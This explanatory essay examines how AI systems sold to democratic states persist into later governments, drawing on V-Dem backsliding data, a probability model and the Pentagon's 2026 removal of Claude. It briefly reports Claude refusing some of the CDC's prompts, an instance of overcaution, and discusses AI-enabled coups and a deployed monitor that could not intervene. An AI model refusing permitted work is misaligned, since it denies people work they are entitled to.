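# When AI Capabilities Outlast the Democratic Government That Received Them

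## The argument and where it comes from

Democratic governments now buy artificial intelligence from private companies. Those systems, and the records fed into them, stay with the state when voters change the government. Tax records are an example of such a handover that doesn't involve AI. For decades, under presidents of both parties, the US tax agency assured immigrants without legal status that the law kept their returns confidential, and many of them filed. In April 2025, after a change of administration, the agency signed an agreement that let immigration officers ask for the home addresses of some of these taxpayers.

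A company that sells AI to a state usually judges the government in office at the time by its laws, leaders and record. According to an old argument in political thought, which people now apply to AI, that judgement is incomplete. The receiving government is the one that takes delivery, and a later government is any that controls the same state afterwards, whether it arrives by election, succession or force. A capability is what the state can do with a system, so the term covers both the software and the data, staff and legal powers that make it useful. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

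1. Governments change. Whoever runs a democracy today will hand the state to somebody else.
2. Capabilities persist. They stay usable after the receiving government has gone.
3. Some later government may misuse them, meaning that it turns them on political opponents, on lawful dissent or on the rules for replacing a government.
4. Withdrawal is unreliable. A supplier, a legislature, a court or a partner state may try to remove the capability and fail, or may never try.

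Conclusion: a supplier that judges a client only by its current government leaves out part of the risk.

Persistence and unreliable withdrawal are closely related. Capabilities persist when nobody acts, because software keeps running and databases keep their records. Withdrawal is a deliberate attempt to end that persistence, and it can fail for separate reasons, such as an unenforceable contract clause.

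A rough formula shows how the premises combine. Let *t* be the chance that a government inclined to misuse takes office within the period the supplier cares about, *p* the chance that the capability still works by then, *m* the chance that this government misuses it, and *w* the chance that somebody withdraws it in time. Each is an estimate on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If *D* is the damage, a judgement of the receiving government alone misses a risk of about

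*t* × *p* × *m* × (1 − *w*) × *D*.

Because the factors multiply, one very small factor makes the whole term small, so a critic needs to defeat only one premise. For example, a supplier that could dependably switch off its system would have little to fear from a bad successor. But the term disappears only if one of the factors is zero, and few people would defend a zero for any of them. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe but modest. Whether the missing term is big enough to change a decision depends on the numbers and on what happens to a democracy that goes without the system.

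### What the state ends up holding

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A handful of companies train such models, at great cost, by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model writes, codes and analyses well. These numbers, called the model weights, are for practical purposes the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help or consent. Because the weights can be copied, a state that returns them may still have a copy, unlike a state that returns a tank.

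Much therefore depends on where the model's weights are stored. Under hosted access, the model runs on computers that the supplier controls. Officials use it over a network, and the supplier can close their account, but anything they have already produced, such as a ranked list of names, remains. Under isolated deployment, the model runs on a government network that the supplier cannot reach, which suits agencies with secret material. The supplier can stop sending newer versions but cannot switch off the one already installed. Many real arrangements fall between the two. For example, a cloud company may run the model on servers reserved for government and so hold some of the controls itself.

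A data integration platform is software that connects databases that different agencies built for different purposes, matches the records that belong to one person, and lets an official search them together. The US company Palantir is the best-known vendor, and England's National Health Service runs a platform on its software. Such a platform doesn't need a frontier model, but adding one lets officials ask questions in ordinary language and search free text, such as case notes and messages, that older software handled badly.

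Under the broad definition, a capability includes records, staff and legal powers as well as a model. A model cannot produce a list of dissidents without records about citizens, and the list is of little use to a government with no officers willing or legally able to act on it. A later government that inherits only the model therefore inherits rather little. But a supplier that withdraws its model leaves the linked records, trained staff and legal powers in place, and a rival's model may replace it within weeks.

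### The case for arming democracies

The opposing view, that giving democracies the strongest AI makes the world safer, is best known from two essays by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Both concern what he calls powerful AI, a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wanted democracies to "have the upper hand on the world stage" when such systems arrive. He argued that autocracies might otherwise overpower the democracies and that somebody has to be able to prevent human rights abuses inside autocratic countries, according to extracts reprinted with replies by North (2025), a commentator hostile to much of the essay.

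The plan is called the entente, and Max Tegmark's rebuttal, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), quotes it at length. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build larger models quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. More and more countries would join, until the remaining adversaries were better off giving up the contest than continuing it. Amodei hopefully called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

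Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which argues that nobody can stop the technology because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies slowed down. He writes that drones can counter drones and cyberdefence can improve, but only for a side whose AI is about as good as the attacker's. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so a modest lead could grow until nobody can close it, and he is not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against a state with such a lead. He therefore supports arming democracies, of which he writes "I simply don't think there is any other way". For the same reason, Anthropic supplies AI to defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and its democratic allies. Ukraine and Taiwan are his most urgent cases.

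The same essay discusses abuse by democracies at length. Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI industries second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors he most worries will use AI to take or hold power. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on their own people. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's role in policing. But AI tools need very few operators, so a government might use them to get around both the safeguards and the norms behind them. He adds that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it.

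His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda without exception. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but only under heavy scrutiny, because he fears a world with too few "fingers on the button". He would also back new civil-liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He thinks the US constitution would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation in a public place, and AI could now transcribe the recordings and infer the speakers' loyalties.

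These limits on use work as long as the government keeps to them or another institution can make it do so. Amodei also sorts states by what they are now, but a state can move to another category and keep the systems it acquired in the first. He touches on this possibility in his remark about erosion but doesn't follow it up. He comes nearer to it when he warns that governments in non-democratic countries could expropriate large datacentres there, and advises caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is less secure. The four premises apply the same reasoning about who may later control an asset to democracies.

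Other critics of the entente have different complaints. Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks that both sides lose a race to build human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it, whoever governs them. North doubts that superior AI in the West would stop bad actors from doing great damage with primitive AI. The technology site The Decoder reported that critics had pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and to its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration service track migrants. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs objected to strengthening the US military because of the president who now commands it. That objection would lapse once voters chose a president the writer trusted, but the argument from later governments applies equally when everyone admires the receiving government, which is probably when a supplier is most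 likely to overlook it.

### Older forms of the argument

The worry about the next ruler is much older than AI. Four American statements of it recur in debates about state power. Taken chronologically, they lay out most of the argument.

The first piece of the argument, its premise about change, appears in its least alarming form in James Madison's Federalist No. 10, a 1787 newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Madison was writing about faction, the tendency of groups to use government against one another's rights and interests. Some people hoped that wise leaders would reconcile the groups. Madison answered: "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." His point requires only that some rulers will be poor, because a constitution has to work under them as well as under good ones. He was more concerned with majorities than usurpers, and he was not thinking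 about tools that one ruler leaves to the next.

The argument's concern with persistence comes from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). The Supreme Court had upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, for staying in an area from which the army had excluded people of Japanese ancestry. Jackson reasoned that a military order tends to end with its emergency, but a court opinion approving the order survives as precedent. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon ready for the hand of any authority" that can plausibly claim an urgent need. The judges who approved the order could not choose who would later rely on their approval, and the Court did not disown the decision until 2018. But Jackson was describing a legal doctrine, and a later government still had to build the means of using it.

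In August 1975, Senator Frank Church of Idaho, who chaired a Senate investigation into abuses by the intelligence agencies, spoke on the television programme *Meet the Press* about the government's ability to intercept messages. He accepted that the country needed this ability against its enemies abroad, which is nearly the same as the case for the entente. He then warned that it "could be turned around on the American people" at any time, and that if a dictator ever took charge, even the most careful private effort to organise resistance would be "within the reach of the government to know". Church thus treated the capability as dangerous whatever anyone's present intentions. He also saw that it could become harder to withdraw, since a population that cannot organise in private loses one of its ways of removing a government. He proposed controlling the technology through law and supervision,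 not giving it up.

Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), argued in a June 2013 interview with Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras for the *Guardian* that only policy restrained the agency. One day, he said, "a new leader will be elected, they'll find the switch", cite some crisis and demand more power, and the result would be "turnkey tyranny". In this account, a change of policy is enough to bring about tyranny, without anyone building anything or staging a coup. Snowden overstated his case, because statutes and a special court also constrained the NSA at the time. But much of what those constraints allowed depended on secret interpretation, which an administration can revise far more quietly than a statute.

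There was also a practical limit, because the NSA collected far more than its analysts could read. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that after spending billions the agency could credit its programme with catching a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s Snowden reporting, thinks language models have removed this limit, so that pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". He bases this on conversations with current and former police and intelligence staff, people inside AI companies, and academics. His article opens with a scenario, which he makes clear he invented, in which agents pose as activists to enter protest groups and prepare mass arrests.

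Amodei identifies a second limit that AI could lift. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. If both limits weaken, a later government would need fewer analysts and fewer willing officers than any government Church or Snowden had in mind, and the premise about misuse becomes easier to satisfy. Amodei's point concerns systems more powerful than those of early 2026, while Ball's concerns systems already on sale.

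### Three ways a government changes

The premise that governments change covers events with little in common, and the other premises fare differently under each.

In an ordinary election, the winner takes office under the rules and expects to leave under them. The whole capability passes to the new government, with the same staff answering to new ministers. But the courts still sit, the legislature can still cut off money, and a supplier can complain in public without much fear. The usual problem at this stage is a lawful change in what the capability is used for, and people will disagree in good faith about whether that is misuse. The use of tax addresses for immigration enforcement is an example. It shows how easily a capability changes hands, but it doesn't show misuse in the sense of the third premise, because immigration enforcement is not an attack on opponents or on elections.

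An elected government that dismantles limits is harder to deal with. It wins fairly, then fills the courts with loyalists, takes control of the election authority, replaces independent officials and leans on the press, often by steps that are each legal. There is no particular day when a supplier must admit that its client has become a different kind of state, and contracts renew automatically in the meantime. The bodies that might order a withdrawal are the ones losing their independence, so in the formula *w* falls because *t* has happened. A supplier that estimates *w* from how the country's courts behave today will therefore be too optimistic. The leader may also be the person who signed the contract, in which case the supplier's judgement was accurate at delivery and wrong some years later, without a change of government in the everyday sense.

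A seizure of power by soldiers, an occupying army or a president who refuses to leave office breaks the rules openly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy, and that a leader preparing to do so could remove many of the safeguards. Contract terms and legal limits count for little after a seizure. Control of the AI then depends on whose network holds the weights, who can cut off a hosted service, and whether the staff turn up for work. A foreign supplier of hosted access has its clearest chance to act in this case, because an open break gives it a reason to close the account the same day, which the slow dismantling of a democracy never quite does. A domestic supplier has no such chance if the new rulers can reach its offices and computers, because they can order it to keep the service running.

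## How often democratic governments turn, and what that does to the odds

Every democracy changes its government sooner or later, and most of these changes would give an AI supplier no reason for regret. The risk depends on how often a change brings in people who would use inherited AI capabilities against their opponents. Nobody keeps a list of such governments, so the closest substitute is research on autocratization, a sustained decline in a country's democratic institutions. Political scientists score every country each year and count these declines.

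### The V-Dem figures

Much of this research draws on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts answer detailed questions, such as how far a government censors the media or obeys its courts, and V-Dem combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms of expression and association that make them fair. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the limits that courts, legislatures and civil liberties place on those in power.

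*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as autocratizing when yearly declines of more than 0.01 on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1 within several years. It treats smaller changes as fluctuation. By this rule, 44 countries with 41% of the world's population were autocratizing in 2025, down from a record 50 in 2021. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 13 of those still are.

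Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive, since 15 of the 28 on their list have already broken down. The list is a weak basis for that conclusion because it includes only declines still under way. South Korea left it after defeating its president's attempt at martial law in 2024, and Russia and Türkiye are absent because their declines ended in stable autocracy. Also, eight of the 13 survivors joined the list only this year or last, so it is too early to know how they will fare.

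The governments on the list have little in common politically. V-Dem blames a right-wing nationalist party in Hungary and a left-wing party in Mexico. It dates the United Kingdom's episode from 2020, a period that covers both Conservative and Labour governments, and attributes it largely to a fall in freedom of expression and the media. The method is slow to identify an episode. The UK was first listed as an autocratizer in the 2026 edition, so a supplier who checked the list in 2023 would not have found it. In Cambodia, small yearly losses since 2015 took a decade to add up to an episode.

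The United States matters most to this subject because several of the largest AI developers are American and sell to their own government. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index was 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, when its rank fell from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. Hungary's score took more than four years to fall as far under Viktor Orbán. V-Dem now classifies the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than 50 years as a liberal one, but marks it as a borderline case that could still belong in the higher category. The largest decline was in the legislature's ability to constrain the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

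Elections didn't contribute to the American decline, and could hardly have done so, because V-Dem's experts score most aspects of elections only in years when a country votes. The 2025 figure carries over those scores from 2024, when V-Dem considers the vote to have been free and fair. The next scores will come from the November 2026 midterms. Some of the conduct that the experts marked down also follows from a constitutional theory that the president alone controls the executive branch. V-Dem calls the theory fringe, while the theory's adherents think the Constitution requires it. The rating is therefore a judgement by named scholars using a published method, and plenty of Americans would reject it.

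### Breakdown and recovery

Two studies by overlapping groups of V-Dem researchers give quite different impressions of what follows a decline. *How democracies prevail* (Boese and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a democracy can survive. It can avoid starting to decline, or it can start and then stop before democracy breaks down. Since 1900 most democracies have avoided decline, though less reliably since the end of the Cold War. The study counts 59 episodes of substantial decline in democracies since 1993, with 36 breakdowns. It finds that only about one democracy in five avoids breakdown once a decline has begun.

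In the same study, democracies were more likely to survive if they had strong judicial constraints on the executive or a history of strong democratic institutions. Wealthier countries were less likely to start declining, but wealth made no detectable difference once decline had begun. These are associations across countries and don't prove that courts save democracies. Still, AI suppliers sell mostly to rich states, and a supplier who treats national income as a sign of safety is relying on a factor that seems to stop helping once decline starts. Judicial independence would be a better indicator to watch.

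In a more hopeful study, *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a democratic turnaround, a decline closely followed by a linked recovery. They later renamed it a U-turn. According to a V-Dem Institute policy brief, 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown and then a recovery, on average within five years of the start of the decline. Over the last 30 years, 54% of breakdowns were followed by such a recovery. Only 11% of declines stopped short of breakdown, according to *U-turns*, Capacity4dev's summary of the brief on a European Commission website.

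In both studies, few democracies halt a decline in time, but the counts end at different points. The brief's two percentages leave about 43% of declines that had ended in neither way by 2023. Some of these were presumably still in progress. The *Democracy Report* gives a higher recovery rate, about 70% for recent decades, but that figure appears to cover all declines, including those in countries that were already autocracies, so it is less relevant to a supplier's democratic clients.

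Recoveries appear fast partly because V-Dem's researchers count a U-turn only if the recovery starts within five years of the end of the decline, which leaves recoveries that start later out of the average. Some recoveries are incomplete or brief. Poland's score has risen since its 2023 election but remains below its 2015 level, and V-Dem's researchers note that the new government has found parts of its predecessor's legacy hard to undo. Zambia became an electoral democracy again by 2022 but lost that status in 2025.

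For a supplier, a recovery shortens the period of danger without preventing it. Five years is roughly one term of office, long enough for a government to do a great deal with a ranked list of its critics. But surveillance tools have not always kept a government in power. V-Dem reports that the government of Mauritius censored the media, harassed journalists and was found to have been wiretapping, and voters then voted it out in the 2024 election. Mauritius is one small country, though, and the tools were old. The recovery rates come from states whose rulers still needed many analysts and willing officers, so they may be a poor guide if AI removes that need.

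### Whether the experts overstate the decline

All these figures rest on expert judgement, so an error that the experts share would affect the breakdown and recovery rates as well as the headline counts. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suspected such an error. They collected indicators that require little judgement and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. One indicator was how well incumbents do in elections, since one would expect them to lose less often if leaders everywhere were rigging the system.

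Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Experts who read the same alarmed coverage may all have become more pessimistic and marked down conduct they would once have let pass. Or leaders may have moved to subtler methods that leave nothing to count. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* does not settle which is right. Little and Meng concede that democracy could be declining only in ways that take judgement to detect, but hold that the existing evidence doesn't justify saying so.

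The journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* printed several replies with the article. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a reply led by Carl Henrik Knutsen of V-Dem, starts from the trade-off every such index faces between covering all of democracy and avoiding bias. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes the same trade-off for people choosing an index. Indexes based on judgement are more open to bias, while those based on counting can miss the aspects of erosion that are hardest to measure.

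Little and Meng also observed that many expert coders and commentators live in the United States. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replied for Freedom House, an American organisation that publishes its own ratings, that most of its analysts don't. Similarly, 61% of V-Dem's coders were born in the main country they score or live there. This weakens the suspicion of an American echo chamber but doesn't remove it, because people in other countries read international news too.

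In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tested the suspicion more directly. They used observable indicators to predict Freedom House, Polity and V-Dem scores, then compared the predictions with the published scores. They found a decline, but it started later and was milder than some of the original indices show. By their estimates, the average level of democracy had either stayed the same or fallen modestly. The Freedom House scores fitted the observable record worst.

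V-Dem's leaders are divided. Four of its five principal investigators, including Knutsen and John Gerring, added a commentary to the 2026 report in which they stand by the data but call some conclusions "overstated and lacking in nuance". They object to weighting countries by population, which means India or the United States can drive the trend, and to the arbitrary cut-offs between regime types. Between 2024 and 2025 the world average on the liberal index barely moved, from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. The four investigators don't dispute the American decline, which they call the largest in a single year in the country's history.

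In their breakdown by component, the average quality of elections has been flat over the past decade in countries that still hold them, which fits what Little and Meng found. The losses came first in freedom of expression and organisation, which are the hardest to measure by counting. In the 2026 report, 32 of the 44 autocratizing governments had increased media censorship and 30 had increased repression of civil society groups. For both, a government would want linked records and software that reads messages. So for a supplier, the indicators least prone to bias may also be the least informative about misuse.

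Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, write that everyone involved in the exchange agrees that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some countries. That is most of what a supplier needs to know, since it deals with particular countries rather than the world average. But anyone estimating the risk in a country with no obvious warning signs has to start from a base rate, and these scholars still disagree about how high it is.

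### From a rate to the odds

A short calculation converts the risk per term into a risk over the life of a capability. Let *p* be the chance, in any one term, that the incoming government would misuse the capability. (The earlier formula used *p* for persistence; here it replaces both *t* and *m*.) Let *s* be the chance that the capability stays usable through a term and is not withdrawn. Let *n* be the number of later terms that the supplier cares about. All the inputs below are illustrative.

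Suppose first that the capability never wears out, so that *s* is 1. Each new government is harmless with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the terms are independent, all *n* governments are harmless with a chance of (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that at least one misusing government inherits the capability is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A risk that looks small at any one election becomes substantial over 20 or 25 years. If the risk at each election, *p*, is 5%, the chance of it happening at least once in five terms is 22.6%. If *p* is 10%, the chance is 41%.

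Now let the capability decay. For the first successor to misuse it, the capability has to last through the receiving government's own term, and that successor has to be a misuser, which gives *p* × *s*. For the second successor to be the first misuser, the capability has to last two terms and the first successor has to be harmless, which multiplies the previous figure by *s*(1 − *p*). Every further term multiplies by the same amount again. Adding up the *n* terms gives

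*ps*[1 − (*s*(1 − *p*))^*n*] / [1 − *s*(1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 5%, *s* at 0.7 and five terms, the contributions are 3.5%, 2.3%, 1.5%, 1.0% and 0.7%, for a total of 9.1%. Nearly two thirds of that risk comes from the first two handovers. Adding more terms never raises the total above about 10.4%, but if the capability never decays, the total approaches 100%.

The table gives the chance that a misusing government inherits a working capability within five later terms.

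| Chance of a misusing government per term (*p*) | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.7 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 16.9% | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 30.9% | 17.0% | 8.9% |

The count by Boese and colleagues allows a crude check on these values of *p*. If about 85 democracies existed at any time during the roughly 27 years their recent count covers, the total is about 2,300 country-years. The 59 declines are then about 2.6% a year, and the 36 breakdowns about 1.6%. Over a four-year term, that gives a 10% chance that a decline begins and a 6% chance that democracy breaks down. So 5% and 10% are not unreasonable values for an average democracy.

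Few suppliers sell to an average democracy, though. A country with a long democratic record and strong courts probably belongs in the 2% row or below it, while one whose government has already begun to replace its judges belongs well above 10%. Decline is also an imperfect proxy for misuse, because some declining governments never misuse the capability, and a government can spy on its opponents in a country that V-Dem rates as stable. If Little and Meng are right that the experts exaggerate decline, the base rate is lower, but halving *p* from 10% to 5% still leaves a five-term risk of 22.6%, down from 41%.

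The number of terms is also uncertain. Peru has had seven presidents since 2021, and voters directly elected only one of them, so a capability there could change hands several times before its software needed replacing. Some relevant handovers happen below the national level. Germany's states run their own police forces, so a state election, such as Saxony-Anhalt's in 2026, decides who directs one of them.

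### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes each term is independent of the ones before it, which is not true of real governments. The United States fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on the liberal index during Donald Trump's first term, never fully recovered, and fell further when he returned to office. When a party that would misuse a capability has narrowly lost an election, its chance of winning the next one is much higher than the long-run average, and a supplier can know this in advance.

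Dependence between terms doesn't always increase the total risk. Suppose a supplier cannot tell whether its client is a country with no risk or one with a risk of 10% per term, and thinks the two equally likely. The average risk is 5% per term, but the chance over five terms is half of 41%, or 20.5%, slightly less than the 22.6% in the table. All of the risk then comes from one kind of country, which makes it more worthwhile to find out which kind the client is.

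A democracy can also decline under a single leader, with no handover. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Orbán's party came to power in 2010, and V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy since 2018, under the same prime minister. The calculation can include such cases if *n* counts re-elections as new terms, but then we have to assess what the government has become in each term, because its name won't show the change.

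Supplying the capability may also change *p*. People inclined to misuse surveillance tools have more reason to seek power in a state that has strong ones, and a governing party that can secretly watch the opposition may find it easier to keep winning. If possession raises *p* from 5% to 7%, the five-term chance with no decay rises from 22.6% to 30.4%. The tools could also lower *p*. Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election after accusations of Russian interference, and a state better able to detect covert campaigns might be less exposed to such interference. If the tools lower *p* to 3%, the five-term chance falls to 14.1%. None of the studies described here measures the effect, and its direction may differ between tools for defending networks and tools for tracking people.

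The formula also gives only the chance of getting at least one misusing government, so it treats the harm as the same whether that government lasts one term or thirty years. But such a government may use the capability to stay in power permanently. With *p* at 5%, five terms and no decay, the expected number of terms under a misuser is 0.25 if misusers leave office on schedule. If the first misuser never leaves, it is about 0.70, nearly three times as many, even though the chance of getting such a government at all is 22.6% in both cases. A government that means to stay will also maintain the capability, so *s* probably rises towards 1 once it takes over. The recovery studies suggest that about half of recent breakdowns were not permanent, so the true figure lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.70, provided that AI doesn't make recovery harder. If nobody can undo the outcome, there is also some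 value in waiting before deciding whether to supply the capability, whatever the odds.

The parties to an election will not agree on *p*. In a bitterly divided country, each side may sincerely expect the other to misuse whatever it inherits. If the two sides alternate in office, supporters of either would then put *p* near 50% and the chance of misuse within five terms near 97%. A supplier that adopted one side's estimate would be taking part in the election. It would do better to define misuse in advance and apply that definition to every party, including the one it likes. People could still argue over whether a particular protest was lawful, for instance, but that is a dispute about conduct, which courts and journalists can investigate.

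Estimates of *p* will therefore remain rough, and suppliers and legislators can do little to lower *p* itself. They have more influence over *s*, which depends on where the model runs, who keeps the records and who has the authority to remove the model or the records. With *p* at 5%, cutting *s* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the five-term chance from 22.6% to 4.6%. That is a larger proportional cut than a supplier would get, with *s* at 1, by choosing a client with *p* at 2% over one at 10%. The sections that follow deal mainly with *s*.

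## How long an AI model lasts inside government systems

The chance *s* that a capability survives a term of office depends first on where the model runs. The location makes little difference to the officials using the model until the supplier stops supplying it.

### What remains when a supplier stops

Access to a model can end fastest when the supplier hosts it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling both for all its customers, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department lifted its order 18 days later and Anthropic restored the models. A hosting supplier can also block individual requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's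 prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

A dedicated government cloud splits this control between two companies, and the developer may be unable to access the cloud provider's servers. Whether the model keeps running then depends on the provider, which often has far more government business to lose than the developer.

An isolated deployment keeps running, but officials may not be able to copy it if the developer has encrypted the weights or tied them to particular machines. A state that receives the weights outright can copy them to other agencies and retrain the model for a task the developer would have refused.

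A government that downloads openly published weights can keep using them without the supplier. A licence may forbid some uses, but nobody can recall the file. A state that trains its own model also keeps the code, the training data and the people who know how to make the next one, though it may still depend on foreign chips.

| Form of supply | Who can stop the model | What the state keeps if the supplier stops | Where newer versions come from |
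|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The supplier, at once | Earlier outputs and its own records | The supplier only |
| Dedicated government cloud | The cloud provider, and perhaps the developer | The model, while the provider cooperates | The developer |
| Isolated deployment | The state | A working model, frozen at one version | The developer |
| Weights handed over | The state | A model it can copy and retrain | The developer, or the state's own retraining |
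| Openly published weights | Each user, for its own copy | Everything it has downloaded | Anyone who publishes weights |
| Model the state trains | The state | The model and the means to replace it | The state itself |

In the best documented case of a government parting with a frontier model, the customer wanted the supplier gone.

### The removal of Claude from the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under President Biden, and were still using it when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The new administration therefore inherited the model without any action by Anthropic. The company then sold more to the new administration. National security staff used Claude Gov, a version made for them, from March 2025, and in July the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

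The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out when the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed every lawful use of Claude and Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said Anthropic would continue serving the department for up to six months, which suggests that the Pentagon could not do without Claude immediately.

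Civilian agencies removed Anthropic's models in days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists their steps in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's personnel office blocked access at once, the Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks, and by the end of the following week the Treasury no longer had the models on its systems. Most of the steps listed involved closing accounts, web pages and network connections, and were just as easy to reverse. After the court suspended the ban in late March, the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, put Anthropic back on its AI platform.

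The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on a fear that the company still controlled Claude after supplying it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic replied in a 96-page filing to an appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks, the Associated Press reported in Newsday in April. The company added that it could not see how the military used the model and had no "kill switch", Axios reported in *Anthropic*.

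In the parallel case in California, Anthropic's head of public sector business described the technical arrangement. The company handed the model to the department or to a contractor, and its role ended there. Anthropic could not read the prompts that officials typed. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. The installed model did not degrade or change on its own, and Anthropic could not patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, the company had to train a new model, which replaced the old one only after cloud companies and the Pentagon had tested it.

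Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing itself as powerless, since its defence depended on it. But the government, which controlled the networks and had every reason to find a back door, produced no evidence of one. By August its lawyers had backed away from the back-door claim, and the California court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government dropped the claim in Washington too. The judges there still upheld a separate ban because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send altered updates.

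The two courts' accounts are consistent. A developer can influence a version of a model before the state installs it, but not once it is running. A later government that distrusts the developer, or fears it might add new restrictions, can therefore refuse updates and keep its current copy. The dispute concerned only Anthropic's access, so the accounts don't establish what Palantir or the cloud companies could do to the same model.

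The phase-out took longer than Hegseth had ordered. A memo of 5 March gave the Pentagon's component organisations 180 days, until 1 September. Some moved early. On 20 March an officer told Rozouvan and Barton, for *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the Maven work had moved "months ago".

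On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after Hegseth's six-month period ended, the Pentagon said in reply to a question from the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline carries the BBC's full report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. They also said it was embedded in Maven.

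That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, though both could be partly right if the main Maven workflows had moved while some units kept older ones. Michael had a reason to report an early finish, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous. On either account, the department missed a deadline its secretary had set, despite his direct order.

### What took minutes and what took months

Replacing the model file was easy, but dealing with everything people had built around the model took months. A source close to Palantir said it was simple to remove one model and install another, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that such a swap takes minutes on a classified network.

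To remove Claude, operators would first have to reconfigure the data feeds through which military units controlled what information reached it and in what form. They would also have to reconfigure the real-time sharing of results with intelligence agencies that relied on Claude too. Removal was expected to take at least three months, according to a Defense One report quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software because it had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, a source told Reuters in a report carried as CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

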